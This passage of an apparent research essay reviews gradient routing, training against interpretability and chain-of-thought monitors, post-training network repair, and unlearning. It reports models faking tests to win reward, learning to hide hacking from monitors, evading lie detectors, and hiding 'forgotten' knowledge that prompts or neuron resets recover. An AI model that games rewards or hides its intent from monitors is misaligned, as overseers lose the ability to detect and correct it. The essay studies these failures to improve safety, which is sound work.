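Absorption means that a developer doesn't have to find every bad example. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model set aside for Spanish, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million tokens. This leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

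Deleting units can damage the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words into 80 units in each of eight layers, then deleted those units. The loss rose by 1.69 on dangerous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary ones, so they had to retrain the model briefly on ordinary text to restore it. After they then tried to reteach the model from two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

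Shilov and colleagues reduced the damage by switching off the reserved part of the network while training on some of the harmless text, so that the rest learned to work without it. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units per layer for biology. Training then took about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

These experiments removed knowledge, but the method also works on behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on number puzzles. The model returned a solution and a test for each puzzle, and earned the reward if the solution passed the test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in an easier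 puzzle. A monitor checked each attempt but detected only the first of these cheats.

The researchers gave the model two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. When the monitor flagged an attempt, they updated only the adapter to be deleted, at double strength. For all other attempts, they updated both. At the same time, they trained the adapter to be kept by itself on programming problems where it could not cheat.

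Before the deletion, the model used fake tests in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, it hardly ever cheated in any of the three ways, and on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model. With the same two adapters but no monitor, the model performed equally well but still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing removed the cheating. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles with these methods.

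A penalty on flagged attempts stopped the fake tests too, but the model then learned to delete the rule about the numbers, which it did in about 26% of attempts. Routing avoids rewarding the model for escaping the monitor, because the monitor only determines which part of the model learns from an attempt and never changes the reward. False alarms also do fairly little harm. If the monitor flags a harmless attempt, the model may lose what it learned from that attempt when the developers delete the adapter, but it keeps everything else.

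The method requires developers to add the deletable part before the fault appears, and it needs a suitable set of problems without opportunities to cheat. Ward and colleagues also tried a version for supervised fine-tuning, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded programming sessions that contained cheating. That model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it, and it solved as many tasks as one trained on perfectly filtered data.

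### Choosing what to learn from each example

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to combine such methods into a general way of training, which the company calls intentional design. A program would split the gradient from each training example into labelled parts, and a person or a language model would decide which parts the network should learn from.

Goodfire gives the example of mathematics solutions written in pirate speech. Ordinary training on many such texts teaches the model both to do mathematics and to talk like a pirate. To predict this, Goodfire multiplies each learned feature's direction by the gradient and weights the result by how active the feature is. In this example, features for pirate speech stand out, along with incidental ones such as encouraging language. A developer could then accept the mathematics and reject the pirate speech. At a larger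 scale, a language model given written principles could make such choices for every training text.

Goodfire says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same habit another way. The company's guiding principle is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent. When Grant and colleagues, two of whom work at Goodfire, removed the "evil" component from the gradient at every layer, the model still reached an evil score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 in ordinary training. Forcing the component to point away from evil lowered the score to 0.5, but the model became incoherent if they did this for more than one pass through the data. The return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM also supports Goodfire's claim.

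Preventative steering and gradient routing, which Goodfire names among its inspirations, fit the principle better because both use a component that accounts for the trait during training and that developers can remove later. However, each handles only one known trait or one category of flagged examples at a time, whereas the full proposal would choose among thousands of features for every example. Bhalla and colleagues, also from Goodfire, come closest to the full proposal. They searched a real dataset for concepts it would teach a model and tried to suppress some of them, with the mixed results described above.

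Goodfire acknowledges that its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts can be long, and there are too many possible attempts to inspect. A feature's meaning can also drift as the network changes, so a label that was correct at the start of a run may later lead a developer to reject the wrong thing.

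## Whether to train a model against its own monitor

A developer whose monitor detects an unwanted trait could penalise the model during training whenever the monitor's reading rises. Byrnes (2026) discusses this idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Many safety researchers consider it dangerous because training might lower the reading without removing the trait, leaving the developer with a faulty model and a monitor that no longer works. This objection is much weaker if the developer instead responds to an alarm by changing the model's activations or gradients, and weaker still if they pause the run and fix the data.

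### The case against

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains a well-known version of the argument that penalizing the bad thoughts a detector finds will partly reduce bad thoughts and partly make them harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turns this into a rule that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it reached that output or on what an inspection tool shows about it.

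The best-known evidence comes from models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to check another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent at first became more capable and hacked no more than an agent trained without the penalty, so the early results alone would have suggested that the method worked. With further training, though, the agent learned to hack while its reasoning looked harmless. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

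*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, reports Josh Levy's objection that the monitor in this experiment was shown the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or "CoT") but not its actions. This may have made it easier for the agent to hide its intent than to solve the task honestly. If so, a monitor shown both might have done better.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

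The model discussed shortcuts less openly, with hacking-related terms appearing 61% less often in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The rise in hacking may have had a different cause, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit loopholes.

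Both cases concern written reasoning, so they apply to neuron-level monitors only by analogy. A developer can read activations in many different ways, so one who has made a detector unreliable may still be able to build another. The closest evidence from inside a network is that misalignment returned in longer training runs under BLOCK-EM's penalty.

### Replies to the objection

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who points out that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers already train on how good an answer looks, and a model can learn to produce answers that only look good. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Activations might be better for some purposes, such as checking whether a model did the right thing only because it knew someone was watching.

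williawa (2026), in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, expects that future alignment methods will look like "training on interp" (interpretability), but thinks that the way a developer does it matters a great deal. One option is to add the reading to the loss. Backpropagation then passes through the monitor and computes how each weight should change to lower the reading. A small change in how the network represents a behaviour is usually easier to learn than giving the behaviour up, so williawa expects this version to fail.

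The other option is to include the monitor's reading in the reward during reinforcement learning. Training then makes better-rewarded attempts more likely, but no gradient passes through the monitor. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate monitor flags 16 as hacking. Perhaps 15 of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts.

The remaining attempt is the weak point, because it earns the same reward as the honest ones. If undetected hacking is also easier or more successful than honest work, it could become more common over a long training run. williawa's argument is therefore strongest for a short run with an accurate monitor, and williawa accepts that it would probably fail against a superintelligent model actively trying to defeat the monitor.

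Experiments with lie detectors support the point about accuracy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises work by the research organisation FAR.AI in which models were trained by reinforcement learning against a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. A strong penalty for departing from the original model also helped. These results are evidence against a blanket ban on training against monitors, but lying in up to a quarter of answers is still a poor result, and a developer may not know how accurate a detector is on lies that nobody has found.

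Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks training them directly on a monitor's readings is almost certainly a very bad idea unless researchers come to understand models well enough to detect every bad thought. He defends a different design, modelled on the human brain. People can feel good or bad because of what they believe about a distant friend, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside its learned model of the world. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, but it doesn't directly rewrite the beliefs that the reward system responds to.

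The equivalent in a neural network would be a monitor that reads one part of the network while its penalty updates only another. No gradient would then train the first part to mislead the monitor. Byrnes later added the correction that if a plan that escapes the monitor arises by chance, the reward can still make the system repeat it. Ordinary language models also aren't divided in this way. A commenter on his essay suggests that gradient routing might divide them, but adds that it isn't clear whether a competitive model could have separate weights for desires.

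### When a penalty leaves more hidden faults

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* weighs the benefit of a penalty against the risk by dividing the models that training might produce into three groups: sound models, models whose deception the monitor can detect, and models whose deception it can't. Suppose their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the penalty eliminates the detectable group and changes nothing else, the chance of a sound model rises from 60% to 86% (60/70), but the chance of a model whose deception the monitor can't detect also rises, from 10% to 14%.

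The penalty can do better than this if what the model learns from it carries over to faults that the monitor can't see. Let R be the factor by which training raises the ratio of sound models to models with hidden faults. The chance of a hidden fault doesn't rise as long as

R ≥ 1 + P(detectable fault) / P(sound)

In the example, R must be at least 1 + 0.3/0.6 = 1.5, so the ratio must rise from 6:1 to at least 9:1. The more often the monitor catches a faulty model, the higher R has to be, because frequent alarms mean that a larger share of the possible models would have to change, and some of those might end up with a hidden fault. This is true even though more examples of a fault should make it easier to train away.

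Nobody knows how to measure R reliably. The essay suggests training against some monitors and testing with others, but R could still differ for faults that none of them detects. It also says that developers should ideally use the monitor's findings to improve the training process before considering a penalty.

Whether a higher chance of a hidden fault is acceptable depends on the fault. A model that sometimes exaggerates how much work it has done is a nuisance whether or not the fault is hidden, so a penalty that makes this much rarer may be worth the risk. For a model that might sabotage its developers, a visible fault is much safer than a hidden one.

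### Changing activations or gradients

The objection applies less strongly to steering, ablation and gradient routing, because they don't reward the model for avoiding the monitor's flags. With gradient routing, for example, a flag doesn't change the reward.

These methods can still make a monitor unreliable if it relies on the same direction. During ablation, the reading along the removed direction is zero whatever the model has learned. Preventative steering can push the reading below its original level, but it acts directly on that direction, so a low reading is poor evidence that the model's behaviour has improved. An engineer who has steered or ablated a direction therefore needs another way to check the repair.

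### Pausing the run to fix the data

A comment on williawa's essay proposes a more cautious use of a monitor for reward hacking:

1. The engineer watches the reading during reinforcement learning and halts the run when it starts to climb.
2. They find the tasks that the model was training on when the reading rose, and pick out those it had suddenly begun to solve.
3. They read the model's answers to find out whether the tasks had a loophole.
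4. They repair those tasks and all others with the same loophole, and build a classifier to detect further uses of it.
5. They return to a checkpoint from before the rise and continue with the repaired tasks.

The monitor's reading never enters the loss or the reward, so nothing in training favours a clean reading. The model could still come to hack in a way that the monitor misses, but only by chance. A false alarm also does less harm than it would with a penalty, because it takes some of the engineer's time but doesn't push a healthy model to change.

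Part of the objection remains. Baker and colleagues, quoted by Mowshowitz, warn that repairing only the loopholes their monitor finds might slightly favour hacks it can't find, though they had seen no evidence of this. Mowshowitz is stricter and counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model as some pressure to hide. That seems right in principle, but a few repairs probably create far less pressure than a penalty at every update.

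A toy example by Matt MacDermott, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes, shows why discarding a bad model can be better than penalising it. Suppose that only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but training can easily get around it. If the developer adds a penalty for failing, every model learns to pass and only 10% are aligned, as before. If the developer instead tries one idea after another and discards every model that fails, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

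0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Half of the accepted models are still misaligned, and the test doesn't distinguish them from the others. An engineer who kept rewinding a run until the monitor raised no alarm would have the same problem. Repairing the data matters because it can remove the cause of both visible and hidden faults, while another attempt with the same data leaves the outcome to chance.

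Finding the cause may be harder outside reinforcement learning. A loophole in a programming task is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but a few hundred subtly wrong medical answers are hard to spot in a large dataset. The change may also build up gradually before the alarm goes off, as it did in Nghiem and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, so an engineer would have to search earlier batches as well as the latest one.

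### Checks to keep out of training

The most important safeguard is a second monitor that developers never use in training. If a second test with the same accuracy but independent errors were added to MacDermott's example, the share of aligned models among those that pass both tests would rise from 50% to 90%. If exactly the same models fooled both tests, the share would stay at 50%. Two monitors built from the same examples and the same layer may well make the same errors, so the second should use different data and, if possible, a different method.

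Nanda and another researcher, Bronson Schoen, disagree about how easily developers could find such a monitor. Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing deeper left to check. Nanda replies that there are many ways to read activations, and some may keep working when others fail. He is more worried about retraining the monitor regularly during the run, since this could teach the model to represent the trait in ways that no similar monitor can read. If the training monitor stays fixed, a new one built afterwards will probably still work. Schoen also expects AI companies to use any method that helps them unless someone has shown that it hides faults, whereas he thinks the companies should have to show that it doesn't.

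A held-out monitor gradually loses its independence if developers keep adjusting their training until the monitor gives a good result. So they should consult it rarely, for example before a release, and rely on the ordinary monitor day to day.

Behavioural tests check what developers ultimately care about, and a change in a model's internal representations alone can't make the model pass them. The tests should include situations unlike those in training, because a model may have learned to behave well only where training penalised it. Grading only behaviour during training still carries some risk. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can make a model's written reasoning look safer than it is, partly because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

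A comparison run helps show what the penalty itself did, as in Google's case. An engineer could train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same data, one with the penalty and one without, and give both the same behavioural tests. If the penalised copy has much lower monitor readings but misbehaves just as often, the penalty has damaged the monitor without repairing the model. The engineer should discard that copy and go back to the checkpoint.

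## Repair during training compared with repair of a finished model

An engineer who finds a fault after training can still go back to a checkpoint, but repeating the rest of the run may be too expensive. The alternative is to repair the finished model.

It makes little sense to leave most mechanical faults until training ends. A run that diverges leaves no usable model to repair. A reset unit does nothing until the network trains further, so in a finished network an engineer might as well delete the faulty unit instead. Developers can choose when to correct unwanted behaviour, because they can still change what a model does after training.

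### Changing a handful of weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe Arachne, a tool that corrects an image classifier's mistakes without retraining it. Arachne needs a few images that the network gets wrong and 200 that it gets right. It considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. For each weight w, it computes two numbers on the wrong images:

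gradient = ∂L/∂w

contribution = a × w

Here, a is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from. The gradient measures how much a change in the weight would affect the error, and the contribution measures how much the weight currently adds to the output. Arachne takes the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each misclassified image, and keeps those that no other weight exceeds on both measures. Suppose three weights have gradients of 5, 3 and 2 and contributions of 1, 4 and 3, respectively. Arachne keeps the first two and drops the third, because the second is higher on both. With five misclassified images, this typically left about five weights to change.

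Arachne then looks for better values with particle swarm optimisation. It creates 100 candidate sets of values for the chosen weights. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards the best values it has found so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. The search stops after 100 rounds at most. It ranks the candidates by a score:

score = (fixed + 1) / (loss on wrong images + 1) + (kept + 1) / (loss on right images + 1)

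"Fixed" is the number of wrong images that the candidate corrects, and "kept" is the number of right images that stay right. Correcting all five wrong images raises the first numerator from 1 to 6, while breaking ten right ones lowers the second from 201 to 191. Because there are so many more right images than wrong ones, the search strongly favors candidates that avoid breaking right images.

Sohn and colleagues mostly tested Arachne on networks whose training they had deliberately stopped early, at 85 to 87% accuracy. They counted an attempt as successful if it corrected at least one misclassified image without causing errors on any of the 200 correctly classified ones. When there was a single misclassified image to correct, Arachne succeeded in 20% of attempts on a clothing classifier, 37% on a classifier of small photographs and 63% on a traffic sign classifier. No attempt succeeded when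 the researchers chose at random which weights to change, so the method depends on finding the right weights.

Arachne did better with several examples of the same mistake. Given five images of cats that the network had misclassified as dogs, it reduced that mistake by 27.5% on the training images and by 21.3% on test images. The repair also made the network misclassify some dogs as cats, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

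The researchers also briefly retrained the networks on the same images. For birds mistaken for deer, retraining corrected 75% of the misclassified images, while Arachne corrected 44%. But retraining usually made the network misclassify at least one of the 200 images it had previously got right, so only 20% of retraining attempts counted as successful, compared with 80% for Arachne. A revised version of the paper, *Arachne* (2019), uses a different search method, and its corrections also fixed an average of 61.3% of unseen cases of the same misbehaviour, compared with 10.2% for a rival tool.

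### Using checkpoints to choose the weights

Arachne chooses weights by their effect on the wrong images alone, so it may pick some that the network needs for images it gets right. NeuRecover, which Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, built on Arachne's approach, tries to avoid this with a saved checkpoint. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the finished network with a checkpoint from one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier. It lists the images that went from right to wrong in that time and those that went from wrong to right.
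2. It finds the weights that strongly affect the newly wrong images and that also changed a lot during the last epoch.
3. It removes from this list any weights that strongly affect the newly right images.
4. It searches for better values for the remaining weights, as Arachne does.

Suppose weights A, B and C strongly affect the images the model newly gets wrong, weights B, C and D changed a lot, and weights C and E strongly affect the images it newly gets right. NeuRecover then changes only B.

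Tokui and colleagues compared this method with Arachne and with retraining the network from scratch with extra data that included the images it had misclassified. The table gives the range of results for nine image classifiers, each trained for ten epochs.

| | Errors corrected | Right answers broken | Classifiers with higher accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 6–18% | 0.7–9.2% | 2 of 9 |
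| Arachne | 6–26% | 0.5–38.2% | 1 of 9 |
| Training again with extra data | 12–46% | 1.1–11.1% | 9 of 9 |

Breaking even a small share of the right answers can cancel the gain from a repair, because a good classifier gives many more right answers than wrong ones. One of the nine classifiers got 8,088 of 10,000 test images right and 1,912 wrong. NeuRecover corrected 16.7% of the wrong answers, or about 320, but broke 4.1% of the right ones, or about 330, so accuracy fell slightly.

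Arachne broke far more correct answers in Tokui and colleagues' tests than in those of its developers, Sohn and colleagues. Its score adds up raw counts, so the balance between fixing and breaking depends on how many misclassified and correctly classified images the engineer supplies. Tokui and colleagues probably gave it many more misclassified images than the one or five that Sohn and colleagues had used. NeuRecover's score uses percentages instead. When Tokui and colleagues replaced it with Arachne's score, the share of correct answers that NeuRecover broke in one classifier rose from 8.8% to 34.7%.

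Retraining gave the best accuracy, but it also changed many answers that had nothing to do with the fault. NeuRecover is more useful when one kind of mistake matters and new mistakes create a lot of work, for example because an expert has to review every failure of a medical system. In tests aimed at a single mistake, such as cats taken for dogs, NeuRecover made 0.2 to 2.0% of the correct answers wrong, while retraining did this to 2.3 to 12.7%. But NeuRecover corrected 2 to 12% of the targeted mistakes, compared with 9 to 36% for retraining.

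### Sixteen repair methods compared

Developers of repair tools tend to test them on different networks and data, which makes the results hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods on the same five image classifiers, which had between 8 and 249 layers. The study kept the images used for repair separate from those used for the final test, which some earlier work had not done.

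Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, usually with better-chosen data. Two change particular layers. Eight, including Arachne and NeuRecover, change the weights of particular units.

| What the method changes | Errors corrected | New errors, as a share of all test images | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.50% |
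| Particular units | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.01% |

These are averages, and the methods within each group differed widely. The methods that changed the network most generally corrected the most errors and also caused the most new ones. A repair corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 combinations of method and network, and ten of those 11 repairs changed the whole network.

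The evidence therefore doesn't support precise changes to a few units as the best way to repair a finished classifier. You et al. suggest that changing units one by one disrupts how they work together, while retraining lets them all adjust.

Larger networks were harder to repair. Arachne corrected 12.7% of the smallest classifier's errors but only 0.3% of the largest's. NeuRecover couldn't run on the largest classifier because the researchers had downloaded it already trained and had no earlier checkpoints. On another network, the checkpoints were too similar for NeuRecover to identify which units were at fault. An engineer who might want to use NeuRecover later has to save checkpoints during training, and saving only the last two may not be enough.

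Running time varied widely. On the largest classifier, Arachne took almost 8 hours and one retraining method took about 12. Apricot, which trains 20 extra networks to work out how the weights should change, took more than nine days on a classifier of small photographs.

Editable Training, one of the 16 methods, changes the training objective so that developers can correct single mistakes after training with less damage to other answers. Where it worked, it corrected an average of 36.5% of errors, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on three of the five networks.

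You et al. tested only image classifiers, and even the largest was tiny compared with a modern language model. Their results are good evidence about the trade-off between fixing faulty behavior and breaking correct behavior, but weak evidence about how well repairing a finished model works for chatbots.

### Repairing before training ends

Most of these methods assume that training is over. Mancu, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *More is Not Always Better*. They trained image classifiers on two real-world datasets for different lengths of time, then repaired them to improve accuracy on the classes where mistakes matter most. They compared the combinations of training and repair using a score they designed, and found that applying a repair earlier in training, and not only at the end, can help.

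The most direct evidence on timing is limited to a four-page workshop paper by Mancu and colleagues. They conclude only that early repair can help, not that it usually does. The result also depends partly on how their score weighs a rare but serious mistake against overall accuracy. The study does not cover language models or traits such as flattery.

If a repair made during training causes new errors, further training may correct them, whereas errors caused by repairing a finished model remain. However, further training could also undo the repair, because it uses the same data and loss that produced the original mistake.

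Tokui and colleagues used NeuRecover to repair the same nine classifiers after five epochs and after ten. Repair reduced accuracy less, or increased it more, at five epochs in five of the classifiers and at ten epochs in the other four. But NeuRecover corrected a larger share of the errors at ten epochs in seven of the nine, and final accuracy was higher at ten epochs in all nine.

This comparison does not fairly test early repair, because the classifiers repaired at five epochs were not trained any further. The classifiers repaired later were better mainly because they had trained for twice as long. A fair test would repair one copy of a classifier at five epochs, train it for another five, and compare it with a copy repaired only at the end. A third copy, left unrepaired, would show whether further training would have corrected the mistakes anyway.

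### Hidden and removed knowledge

Attempts to remove knowledge from finished language models provide a stronger argument for acting early. In unlearning, developers train a model to forget something it has learned, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it.

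The usual test of such a model is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, the researchers checked this result by removing the letters A to D and comparing the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

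The researchers also looked at how the models hid their knowledge. In some, text about cybersecurity scrambles the model's internal calculations. These models did best on the usual test, so a developer relying on it would probably have chosen one of them. In other models, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it.

Small changes could bring the answers back. Two of the unlearning methods shifted the model's activations in one direction when it read a question about cybersecurity. When the researchers removed that shift, the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A model of the kind they tested has about 460,000 neurons, and in a few cases resetting a few dozen of them to their earlier state recovered some of the answers.

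凤凰网 also describes an earlier test, by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in 2024, that doesn't require looking inside the model. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then asked it about the rest. Nobody could have worked out the remaining facts from those in the fine-tuning data, so a model that had lost them should have failed. The tested model's accuracy on them returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

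An attacker may be able to recover forgotten facts without retraining the model. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft report that models which seemed on standard tests to have forgotten something could still output it when the researchers changed the questions or used strategic prompts. They recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That is the highest figure, not an average, so it doesn't show how often unlearning usually fails.

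Proving that a large model has lost a piece of knowledge is hard because nobody can interpret all of its weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies unlearning in two-layer networks, where researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights.

Newer methods may do better. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks a model's weights into interpretable features and removes those linked to a chosen concept. This lowered accuracy on the concept to as little as 7.7%, and the removal was up to 38% more robust than with earlier methods. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) attribute part of the problem to the embedding table, which most methods leave alone. They think that editing it as well makes the knowledge harder to recover.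 Hidden knowledge may therefore be partly due to weaknesses in current methods, rather than an unavoidable result of repairing a model after training.

Hiding knowledge can also be enough if a company runs a model on its own servers and only needs to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous answers. Hiding is a much weaker safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can then fine-tune the model or reset its neurons.

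### Keeping knowledge out in the first place

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge, or to confine it to a part that developers can remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) takes the first approach by filtering individual tokens out of the pre-training data. The paper argues that current unlearning methods fail after only a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning intended to bring the knowledge back. It suggests that models aren't organised in a way that lets developers remove a single ability after training.

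Shilov and colleagues used their version of gradient routing to confine knowledge of biology to a few units and one attention head, which they then deleted. An attacker afterwards needed about seven times as much retraining to restore the knowledge as after conventional unlearning. This is good evidence that removal planned during pre-training can last longer than a later repair, although their models were small.

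In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented a related method, GRAM, which puts dual-use knowledge (knowledge that can be used harmlessly or harmfully) into separate modules. The developer can switch these modules on for some users and off for others. Anthropic has not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or in a production training run, and its tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

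These results support planning ahead more than repairing a model in the middle of a run. Filtering works because the model never sees the text, and gradient routing works because part of the model is reserved for the knowledge before the model learns it. If an engineer first notices the problem halfway through pre-training, the model already contains the knowledge, and removing it is difficult in much the same way as at the end. The engineer can still return to a checkpoint from before the model learned it.

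### Critical learning periods

Some damage from early training seems to last even after its cause is removed. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. Networks that were switched early enough recovered, but those switched too late ended with lower accuracy, even after much more training on sharp pictures. The researchers compared them to children whose eyesight may never develop fully because a cataract was removed too late.

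The kind of fault also mattered. Training on upside-down pictures at the start did no lasting harm, presumably because edges and textures look much the same either way up, and the early layers could keep using what they had learned. Blurred pictures lack fine detail, so the early layers never learn to detect it.

An engineer should therefore quickly correct a fault that affects the basic patterns a network learns first. But the researchers changed the input data, not single units, and they studied classifiers that started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned those patterns. In the fine-tuning runs that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, misalignment from insecure code mostly appeared late, after the model had learned most of its task, so the important period was near the end.

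### Reasons to wait

A little further training can reverse some behavioural faults. Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by fine-tuning it, then trained it on good examples. After 35 steps, it was almost aligned again. If a repair is that quick, a developer may gain little by monitoring every step of the original run.

However, such a repair might only hide the fault from ordinary tests, as in the cases that *Conditional misalignment* reports. A developer who relies on quick realignment should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble its earlier training.

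Another reason to wait is that only the finished model shows its final behaviour. In one of the NeuRecover experiments, a classifier went from right to wrong on about 730 of 10,000 test images during its tenth epoch and from wrong to right on about 910 others. Its accuracy rose by less than two points, although more than 1,600 answers had changed between right and wrong. An engineer who had tried to repair each mistake at the ninth epoch would have spent much of that effort on mistakes that were about to disappear. (These networks had not finished learning, so they probably changed more per epoch than a nearly finished one would.)

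Language models also go through several stages of training. A model that has only finished pre-training may continue a rude conversation rudely, but later fine-tuning usually teaches it to be polite. Correcting rudeness during pre-training could therefore be wasted work, and might make the model worse at recognising rudeness.

Developers who wait until training ends can still find out what it changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. The difference reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the text is unrelated to it. Adding the difference to the model's activations made the model write text similar to the fine-tuning data. The method needs only the original and final models, not a series of checkpoints. It may be less informative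 after a long run on varied data, which doesn't push the activations towards any one subject.

A developer can also try several corrections on copies of a finished model and discard those that do too much harm. The developer can do the same with a checkpoint during training, but has to guess how each correction will affect the rest of the run.

### Weighing the two

The table compares the two approaches for faults of behaviour and knowledge. Its figures come from different kinds of model, so they illustrate each point but can't be combined into an overall score.

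| | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Regular measurements in every run, including healthy ones, plus any steps that have to be repeated | Only a final test, unless it finds a fault. Repair took Wang and colleagues 35 steps, but some classifier repairs took days |
| Side effects | May disturb a healthy run or block useful learning. Further training may restore what a repair breaks | In the tests by You and colleagues, 0.9 to 1.9% of test images became new errors on average. The damage stays unless the model is trained further |
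| False alarms | More likely, because some faults disappear by themselves | Less likely, because the behaviour is final |
| Durability | Good if developers planned the removal in advance: restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining in the tests by Shilov and colleagues. A fault can return if the run continues, as it did with BLOCK-EM | Often poor for knowledge: 14 of the 23 models that Shone and Dunlap examined still recognised most of the right answers |

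A company can turn part of this comparison into a calculation. Whichever approach it chooses, it needs to test the finished model, so the cost of that test makes no difference. Monitoring during training is then worth its cost if

p × d × (L − E) > M + a × C

where p is the chance that a run develops the fault, d is the share of faults that the monitor catches, L is the cost of a late repair and E that of an early one. M is the cost of monitoring one run, a is the chance that a run sets off an alarm, and C is the cost of checking an alarm.

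All the figures in the following example are invented. A training run costs $1 million. Monitoring it costs $10,000, and checking an alarm costs $5,000. The monitor catches 90% of faults and also raises an alarm in 20% of healthy runs. An early repair means repeating a tenth of the run, for $100,000. A late repair is a short round of fine-tuning for $20,000, but it works only 75% of the time, and when it fails, the company has to repeat the whole run. The average cost of a late repair is therefore

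L = $20,000 + 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $270,000

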